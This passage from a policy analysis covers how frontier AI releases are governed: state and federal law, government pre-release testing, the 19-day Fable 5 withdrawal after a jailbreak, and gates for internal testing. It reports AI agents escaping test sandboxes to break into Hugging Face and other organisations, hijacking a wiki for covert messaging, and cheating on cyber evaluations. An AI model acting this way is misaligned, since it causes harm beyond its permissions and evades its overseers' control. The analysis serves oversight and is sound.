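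On 18 November, Newsom's administration recommended strengthening the law. It said the state should set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and gain the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). AB 1 would carry out some of these ideas and place evaluators inside companies. Requiring the state's approval before each launch would go further than a shutdown order, which could stop a model after launch.

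### Federal efforts to override the states

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's warning about "50 discordant State" standards. An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Overriding SB 53 would require Congress to pass a law that displaces it, or a court to find that it conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law.

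Congress has been reluctant to block state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump's order didn't stop states from legislating. Hochul signed the final version of New York's law three months after the order, and Illinois then passed a law with a stronger means of checking compliance. In November 2026, Newsom urged Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum that states could exceed.

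Under SB 53, developers can choose to follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's if the Office of Emergency Services recognises it as equivalent or stricter. This avoids duplicate incident reports, but developers must still publish a framework and a transparency report.

New York and Illinois modelled their laws largely on California's, so developers have less reason to complain about these three laws than they would if each state defined a frontier model differently or demanded a different report for the same launch. A single federal law could still simplify compliance and close the computing gap nationwide. But if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their duties, following a safety framework would again be mostly voluntary for developers in the United States.

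## What happens when a government tests a model before release?

Developers voluntarily give government agencies early access to unreleased models. The agency tests the model and reports its findings, and the developer decides whether to change the model, delay it or launch it anyway. The leading agencies, one in the United States and one in Britain, cannot block a release. But in June 2026, another part of the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model three days after launch, even though government testers had tried to break its safeguards beforehand.

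### From agreement to findings

The US agency that tests models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 5 May 2026, NIST announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after their public release.

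Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed. Testing these versions shows what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, but not how hard it is to get past them. CAISI also needs the protected version to test that. Anthropic now promises to supply both versions for models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security.

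Government testers can work in classified settings and bring in experts from other agencies. They may know things about weapons or foreign hackers that a company's own testers can't learn. But a developer may receive a warning without the evidence behind it, and then have to decide how far to trust the warning.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says it tests leading systems before release, helps developers make them safer, and informs British and allied governments. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research into more than 30 frontier systems. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but an agency can evaluate the same system several times, so these totals don't show which agency has tested more models.

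### What the agencies can afford and what they publish

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That puts AISI's budget at roughly $80 million. If CAISI spent all its money on 20 evaluations a year, it would have $500,000 for each.

In July 2026, AISI warned that cheaper tests may understate a model's cyber risk and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An agency that can't afford enough computation might therefore rate a model as harmless when a well-funded attacker could make it dangerous. AISI also reported that month that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. When a model cheats, its score may reflect a flaw in the test more than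 its hacking skill, so testers have to check how it got its answers.

CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. It got a new director in April, but he was gone within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. ABC News reports that officials recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could influence the findings, while others think the connection could bring CAISI more attention and money. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would establish the agency in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By November, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, adopting "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

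There is little public evidence that either agency's findings have changed a release. NIST says its agreements have driven "voluntary product improvements" but gives no examples. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed safeguards despite CAISI's finding about how long the model could keep making progress. The clearest case of agency testing bearing on a model's availability is CAISI's retest of the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, and the public account of that retest comes from Anthropic.

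The agencies may have prompted many fixes that nobody announced. Outsiders are now even less likely to find out, because CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, Congress began asking why. AISI still publishes some results, including a July joint assessment with CAISI that found the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed US models in cyber capability.

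### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, the basis for the voluntary federal review, was issued on 2 June, two months after Anthropic revealed how good its Mythos model was at hacking. The order directed officials to develop classified tests of models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

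The order also called for a voluntary framework. Under it, developers can ask whether a model in development qualifies as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. One aim is to let those partners strengthen critical infrastructure before attackers have similar tools.

The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. If those partners had the model for two weeks before the launch, the government could have it up to 44 days before the public. The label depends only on cyber capability, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

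The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement, but it preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. It therefore did not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls against Anthropic ten days later.

Officials had 60 days to design the framework and met the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The White House planned to discuss it with industry partners on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House did not intend to publish the framework and that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

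The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The White House does not appear to have published it since.

A government has good reason to keep its tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on tests it had seen, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules on which models need testing. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the benchmarks classified and publishing a threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Large companies need a published threshold less because they have seen the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of that preview and that a coalition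 from the left and right wants the framework published.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

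At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. The directive required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, in any country, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic said the letter did not detail the government's national security concern. The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The model had identified some software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the administration's broader fear that military or intelligence agencies in countries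 such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak added little marginal risk. It said that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. It argued that no frontier developer could launch anything new if governments recalled models over such narrow jailbreaks.

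This argument is strong on the harm from what the researchers obtained, but weaker on whether the safeguards could be trusted. Within three days of launch, officials knew that outsiders had a way past the safeguards, and they couldn't be sure that the next bypass would be as harmless. The government has not published evidence that would let the public judge how serious it thought the danger was.

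The directive was also legally unusual. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and a rule meant to keep goods from foreign military-intelligence users. The department had not previously treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of cloud software in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown found a factual basis for the department's concern about foreign military intelligence, but no precedent for applying such a rule to every foreign person worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

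On 26 June, the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after a 19-day shutdown. According to Sobhan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to:

- look for security risks and deal with them proactively
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
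- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. He said publicly that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). That standard is vague enough to cover much more than cybersecurity.

Anthropic separately promised to assign staff and computing power to government testing and to share new safeguards so officials could test them independently. It had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases but refused harmless coding requests more often.

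According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the department that had ordered the restrictions. If Anthropic's account is accurate, officials either had concerns that CAISI's tests did not cover or acted before they had its advice.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June, two weeks after the directive. It had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman announced this as "bad news" and said it was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

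According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The request had therefore delayed permission for a general release by 12 days. The voluntary framework didn't exist yet, so OpenAI had no agreed procedure or deadline. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the government's approach to approvals was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

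### The dispute over British testing

In September, Washington asked US developers not to share new models with AISI before release. It reversed that request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the administration nor the companies immediately commented, so the reasons for both moves are unclear.

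A government might want to limit access because each extra organisation that handles an unreleased model creates another opportunity for theft. But AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards only months earlier, and it has about eight times CAISI's budget. Without AISI, an approver would lose a second opinion from one of the few official testers with the money to run expensive evaluations. Developers may now share their models again, but the secret framework could contain its own limits on foreign access, so outsiders can't tell how likely this permission is to last.

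### How voluntary is the review?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these interventions amount to a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". In its view, OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and knew what consequences it might face if it refused. The evidence for this is circumstantial, since OpenAI described the limited launch as part of its ongoing work with the government, and there is no public evidence that officials threatened the company.

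The incentive to cooperate exists even without a threat. Suppose cooperating delays a launch by 12 days, while refusing makes a 19-day shutdown more likely. If each day of shutdown costs five times as much as a day of delay, because customers already rely on the model, the shutdown costs as much as 95 days of delay. Cooperating is then cheaper if refusing would raise the chance of a shutdown by more than about 13 percentage points (12/95).

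The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch but later forced Anthropic to withdraw the model. A developer can therefore face the same delays as under a licensing system without getting the assurance a licence would provide. Anthropic supports a statutory power to block unsafe releases but objected to the lack of a clear and transparent process.

Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress points out that officials could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's, or give early access to one political party and not the other. These abuses are hypothetical, and the think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But without published rules, a company that suspected unfair treatment would struggle to prove it. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes the problem as case-by-case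 interventions that leave the industry uncertain. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch".

In the administration's defence, testing before a launch will always miss some problems, and a government needs a way to act quickly when it learns of a serious one. Officials imposed the Fable 5 restrictions within days of the model's release and lifted them in under three weeks, after Anthropic improved its safeguards. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 ended even sooner. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the administration had never before ordered a company to restrict a model, and such interventions are likely to become more frequent as AI grows more powerful.

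The administration has since sought further promises from developers. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to a pact that includes independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems (The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026)). On 3 December, the administration and the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) set an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The pact isn't binding, but the government has other ways to put pressure on a company that misses a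 deadline.

An approver should treat a government test as evidence about the model, not as permission to release it. Before launch, the company should ask the agency about any unresolved concerns and prepare to restrict access by country or type of customer at short notice. Anthropic had to cut off its American users because it couldn't tell them apart from the foreign nationals the directive covered.

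## Does a check at public release come too late?

Government testers and most company approvers examine a model most closely just before its launch. By then, the developer may have spent months testing the model and using it for real work, sometimes with weaker safeguards than customers get. In 2026, several AI agents caused harm during this period. The release gate is still necessary, because launch is when attackers and millions of other people first get access. But it can't prevent harm that occurs before launch, and it may not apply at all to a model the company never plans to release.

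### What went wrong in 2026

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that the company never intended to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Unlike the research model, GPT-5.6 had already passed OpenAI's release gate. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

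That disclosure led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by 9 September. It wrote that month, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

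In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Incident | Had the developer released the model? | Which gate had it passed? | When did authorities know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | GPT-5.6 Sol, yes; the research model, no | Release gate for GPT-5.6 Sol; none for public release of the research model | By the week of 21 July |
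| Anthropic's four cases | Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were commercial models; another was for internal research | No public release gate for the research model | At the latest when Anthropic published them, on 30 July for three and by 9 September for the fourth |
| Australian Medicare portal | Unclear | Unclear | September, about three months later |

For Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, it matters little whether the tests came before or after launch, because the fault was in the test environment, which a launch review would not normally examine.

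European officials also had trouble getting timely reports. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, where they exchanged messages and left some 18,000 posts. The company did not confirm this until 5 September, after researchers had found the posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission would not say when it received the report. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that OpenAI also failed to report a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages.

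OpenAI said the field has no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI has signed the EU's Code, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The article accepts that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not fit neatly into any of the Code's categories. A company that waits for measurable harm before reporting anything may therefore comply with the rules and still leave officials unaware that its containment is failing.

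### Why the release gate missed the danger

OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It later found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could cut the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. If the finished product compromised infrastructure once in 10,000 tasks, the version under test might do so once in 100. An approver who saw only the product's results would badly underestimate the danger inside the company.

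GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier approval offered little protection because OpenAI had approved the model for customers with its safeguards on. That approval provided little evidence of how the model would behave in a hacking test with the safeguards off.

There are good arguments against adding another gate. Far more people can use a released model than one in a laboratory, so misuse is mostly a problem after launch. The direct damage from these incidents was limited, and Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. Extra controls also slow research. OpenAI says its response to the Hugging Face incident caused significant costs and delays.

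Staff need to test a model to find out how dangerous it is, so they must decide whether a test is safe before they have its results. If approval for tests is too slow, they may run fewer, which would leave the approver at launch with weaker evidence.

The solution is to base the earlier decision on the test environment. Staff can assume that an untested model is at least as capable as the company's best existing one, add a margin, and ask whether the environment would contain it. Because they don't need to prove that the model is safe for customers, the earlier gate is narrower than the release gate and should usually be quicker.

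### Existing gates for internal use

If Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks than any model it has publicly analysed, it promises to publish an analysis within 30 days. The promise covers risks from misaligned models in high-stakes settings and from automated research. Anthropic also includes these models in its regular Risk Reports, along with any internal model it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

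The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion about the risk. If staff began using a model on 1 March and the company reached that conclusion on 31 March, the analysis would be due on 30 April, two months after the work began. The rule is therefore valuable for disclosure but does little to stop an unsafe test. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, but people could disagree about whether an individual test is "relevant" and so needs approval.

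OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mainly covers models it has deployed externally. It applies only "in some cases" to internal use, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. When OpenAI judges the residual risk acceptable, it may approve a model for continued development and internal use "where applicable". The framework doesn't specify which internal uses qualify, so staff could reasonably disagree about whether it covered the research model in the Hugging Face test.

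OpenAI seems to have recognised the gap. In a statement that thezvi quotes, it called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires automated monitoring of their written reasoning in all training by trial and error and all evaluations that involve tools. For its Astra-class models, the requirement covers every use with tools.

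Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations after finding that Claude had accessed real organizations during testing. It planned stronger containment, wider monitoring and closer oversight of outside test environments before resuming, according to The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Claude Accessed Real Organizations During AI Security Testing*. These conditions are in effect a gate before public release, although Anthropic set them only after the incidents. California law adds some outside visibility by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use.

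### What an earlier gate should check

Containment is the first thing to check. In Anthropic's three cases, a written assurance that the environment was offline would have been wrong, so someone who didn't build the environment should try to reach the internet from inside it shortly before the test starts. They should repeat the attempt after any change, and test a partner's environment as well as the company's own.

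One barrier isn't enough, however well staff have checked it. OpenAI had tested its environment, but the agents found flaws nobody knew about. If two independent barriers each fail in 2% of tests, both will fail in 0.04%. Barriers that rely on the same software aren't independent, so they can fail together.

The approver also needs to know what the agents have permission to do and which accounts, tools and machines they can reach. Permissions should include a safe way to give up on a task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their unauthorised message board during the incident. Before a long test, staff should look for tasks that may be impossible and make sure agents can report them and stop, as OpenAI is now training its models to do.

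Monitoring should cover every run. If each of Anthropic's first three cases involved a single run, they happened about once in 47,000 runs. A reviewer who read 100 runs at random would have had about a 0.2% chance of seeing one of these cases. Automated monitors can cover every run, but only if the developer turns them on. OpenAI was already monitoring most of its internal use of coding agents and many of its frontier training runs, but not the evaluations behind the Hugging Face break-in.

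The gate should establish who may authorise a test, who may stop it and who may restart it. An OpenAI team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that activity and access were. Staff fixed the system they knew was affected, and the evaluations resumed before anyone understood the wider danger.

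OpenAI says it has since clarified who can stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A good general rule would let anyone on the team stop a test but require a named person outside the team to approve restarting it. That person should first receive a written explanation of what went wrong.

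Nobody could approve 141,000 runs one at a time. A company could instead approve a type of test for a set period and reserve individual approval for the riskiest combinations, such as a highly capable model with reduced safeguards and access to tools.

### Does the law reach a model still in testing?

The Hugging Face break-in did not trigger California's SB 53, which expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. California sued on 16 November under broader laws that can apply to what a company does before release.

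Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. He also argues that the company is a public nuisance because it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from that conduct, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

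California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI's best-known defence is that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified.

Incidents at Anthropic and Google support OpenAI's complaint about being singled out, but they don't rebut the charge that it should have foreseen this one. The signs its staff noticed in May are more relevant to that charge, and OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of them should have led to an earlier response. The court will still have to decide whether those signs made a break-in at another company foreseeable.

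In Europe, the argument is about whether the AI Act applies at all. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their incidents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin. In its first requests to developers, the office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Formal investigations of the two companies could open in December or slip to January, Stanciuc reports, citing Bloomberg.

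Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts these tests outside the Commission's authority. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around placing things on the market and putting them into service. On that view, a model that has not left the company is not yet a product the Commission can regulate.

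The Commission replies that developers must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life, starting with its first large training run. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption in Article 2 also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though it is debatable whether a test meant to stay sealed becomes a real-world test when an agent escapes.

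The case for the exemption looks weakest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and is stronger for the research model responsible for most of the break-in. This is awkward because a developer could have the fewest legal duties for the model it considers too dangerous or too experimental to sell. The exemption is meant to let researchers work without treating every prototype as a product, and that purpose fits a sealed experiment much better than one that reaches another company's computers.

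Even if the Act applies, some of the Commission's powers suit these cases poorly. The power to withdraw a model from the market has no effect on a model that was never placed there. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also pointed out to Soares that a company can say it has shut down the model and is using a different one. He suggested that regulators clarify what safeguards they could require, perhaps including limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems.

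### When to reopen a decision

A decision to use or release a model depends on facts that can change, so the record should list what would reopen the decision. OpenAI's framework mentions further training that materially changes a model's abilities, new uses that materially raise the risk, and serious incidents. The EU's Code has similar triggers for updating a Model Report. A company also needs to decide what happens to the model during the new review.

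New tools can change a model's risk even when its weights stay the same. A model that only answers questions may be safe enough, but the same model with access to email, payments or a company's servers can act on its mistakes. The developer should repeat the relevant tests before connecting a powerful tool, since customers may start using it within minutes.

Further training can change how a model behaves as well as what it can do. OpenAI's investigation found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the Hugging Face research model. A safety test near the start of that run would have given false reassurance about the final model. For long runs, staff should repeat a short set of tests at fixed points and treat a sharp change in the results as a reason to stop.

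A new attack raises new doubt about whether the safeguards work. The response should depend on how widely the attack works, because a trick that produces one harmless answer doesn't justify the same action as a method that defeats most of the filters.

Incidents should lead to a review even if they happen at another company, as OpenAI's disclosure led to one at Anthropic. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate what caused the most serious ones. Independent researchers would ideally conduct or at least review those investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The log would reveal repeated near misses that separate teams had considered minor.

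For a severe trigger, the safest default is to suspend the affected use until someone with authority approves its return. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* credits OpenAI with doing this when it took a misaligned model it was using internally offline while it built new safeguards. For a less serious trigger, a company can leave the model running but set a deadline for the review, so a temporary exception doesn't become permanent.

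### Rolling back a model

A developer can undo an internal deployment more easily than a public one. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and cut off researchers' access to it, according to OpenAI (2026). No customers depended on the model. But during the incident, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The controls for stopping a model should therefore run on systems the model can't reach.

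Rolling back a hosted public model usually means moving customers to an earlier version, which works only if that version is still available and safe enough to use. Staff should practise the switch before launch, including how to handle agents that are partway through a task.

Noticing the problem often takes longer than the rollback. If an attack succeeds 40 times a day, and the company needs five days to notice it and one day to roll back, there will be 240 successful attacks. Halving the rollback time would prevent 20 of them, while halving the detection time would prevent 100.

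Downloadable weights can't be rolled back in this way. Altman raised this concern in July 2025, when OpenAI postponed an open-weight model for more safety testing, according to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). A developer can ask websites to remove copies and publish a safer version, but an attacker has no reason to install it. A US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or throttle dangerous models, according to OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). Such an order would not reach copies already running on private computers.

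Before releasing weights, an approver has to consider new tools, further training and new attacks. If the model were hosted, the approver could leave these for a later review. One cautious approach is to offer the model as a hosted service for several months before releasing the weights, while the developer can still switch it off.

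## How should the internal record and the regulatory filings fit together?

A company that releases a frontier model has to explain its decision to its own staff in an internal record, and to officials and the public in regulatory filings. Staff may need the record years later to see what they approved and why. The safest arrangement is to write the record first, draft the filings from it, and give final approval only when the filings are complete.

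The internal record has to hold what a public report leaves out. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, points out that a system card condenses the internal file, so readers may see the outcome without the evidence behind it. If they ask which tests support a claim and who approved it, the company can answer only if it recorded both.

### What goes into the record

The record should start by stating the exact version of the weights, standing instructions, filters and tools, and who will get access and where. If one approval covers several products, it should also list the results that staff carried over from one product to another. For example, OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same model with more computation, and tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computation could matter (*GPT-5.5 System Card*,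 2026). That is reasonable, but the approver needs to know which product each result came from.

For each test, staff should record the result, the date, who ran it, what it could not show and which components it depended on. The list of components is easy to forget, but staff need it to tell which results still hold after a change. For example, a new filter invalidates tests of the old filter but not tests of what the model can do without safeguards.

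Next come the residual risk and the acceptance criteria, which staff should copy in before they have any results.

The internal record needs to list every departure from the safety framework, with the reason for it and the name of the person who agreed to it. Companies that sign the AI Office's Code of Practice need this list anyway, because their regular framework assessments must cover every failure to follow the framework since the previous assessment.

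Legal and compliance reviewers should use the internal record to document their findings and any hold they placed on the release, but keep privileged advice in a separate document. The record should also include objections in their original wording, with the approver's answers.

A condition of release needs an owner, a deadline and a consequence if the owner misses it. A condition such as "monitor closely" has none of these. The record should also name the people who oversaw the risk, managed it, monitored its management and provided assurance, rather than give only their job titles, because people change jobs. The European Commission analyses these four responsibilities in its report on the Code.

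Finally, the approver should list the events that would end the approval, in enough detail for an engineer on a night shift to recognise them.

### How long to keep it

The Code requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards for ten years. Signatories must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment, but the ten-year rule appears before that passage and may not cover it. A company should keep its record of those decisions for ten years anyway, because readers can't tell from test results alone why it released the model.

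Signatories don't have to keep all this in one place and may compile some of it when the AI Office asks. Waiting until then would be risky, because the AI Office can set a deadline and the people who made a decision may have left.

The ten-year period starts when a model goes on the market, so it never starts for a model the company refuses to release. The company should still keep the record of a refusal for ten years from the decision, because it is useful when a successor comes up for approval. The Code's five-year minimum for keeping incident records can also expire while the model is still in use, in which case the company should keep them longer.

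Nobody should be able to overwrite an entry. If one turns out to be wrong, staff can add a dated correction and leave the original visible.

### An invented release

The company in this example, Tarn, is invented, as are its model and staff. Tarn plans to launch a hosted model, Tarn 4, in the United States and the European Union on 15 June 2027. It has signed the Code and counts as a large frontier developer under California law. The legal dates follow the rules as they stood in early December 2026.

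Tarn's acceptance criteria allow its filter to miss at most 1% of dangerous biological requests, measured by the 95% upper bound. This is the record that its approvers signed:

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Version and scope | Weights 4.0, filter 8.1, standing instructions 12. Hosted release in the US and EU. Advanced cybersecurity functions switched off. |
| Evidence | Biology: 1 miss in 600 requests. Cybersecurity: Tarn's testers found no universal jailbreak of filter 8.1. Government testers found one for filter 7 and have not finished testing filter 8.1. |
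| Limits of the evidence | Nine in ten biology requests were in English. |
| Residual risk and criteria | Biology: upper bound of 0.8% against a limit of 1%, so acceptable. Cybersecurity: acceptable only while the advanced functions are off. |
| Departures from the framework | Outside testers had filter 8.1 for 3 working days instead of 20. The framework allows this if the affected functions stay off. |
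| Legal and compliance findings | Both filings complete. No export restriction. Compliance hold lifted on 11 June. |
| Dissent | M. Lind, biology tester: "We know too little about other languages." Answer: agreed; test five more by 15 July. |
| Conditions and owners | Language test: Lind, by 15 July, or block biology requests in those languages. Outside check of filter 8.1: Okafor, before the advanced functions open. |
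| Names, roles and dates | Approved on 11 June 2027 by A. Ruiz, chief executive, and D. Okafor, head of safety. Risk owner: J. Sato, head of product. Oversight: board risk committee. Assurance: P. Weiss, head of internal audit. |
| Events that end the approval | New weights, filter or tools. A jailbreak that works on more than half of Tarn's standard set of dangerous cybersecurity requests. A biology miss rate above 1%. |

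The calendar runs from 60 days before launch to 180 days after it. Tarn notified the Commission about the model months earlier, during training.

| Day | Date in 2027 | Step (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| −60 | 16 April | Open the record, enter the acceptance criteria and give each filing an owner |
| −56 | 20 April | Freeze weights 4.0 and filter 7, and give them to government testers and independent evaluators |
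| −28 | 18 May | Outside testers report; staff begin drafting the filings |
| −26 | 20 May | The US government's 30-day access ends |
| −14 | 1 June | Technical, legal and compliance reviewers finish their first review; last day to confirm a change to the framework |
| −11 | 4 June | Engineers replace filter 7 with filter 8 |
| −8 | 7 June | Filter 8 fails the biology test |
| −5 | 10 June | Filter 8.1 passes; reviewers check the changes and the approvers make a provisional decision |
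| −4 | 11 June | Staff complete the filings and the approvers sign |
| 0 | 15 June | Launch; send the Model Report to the AI Office and publish the transparency report |
| 30 | 15 July | Language test due |
| 35 | 20 July | Government testers report a new jailbreak; approvers reopen the decision |
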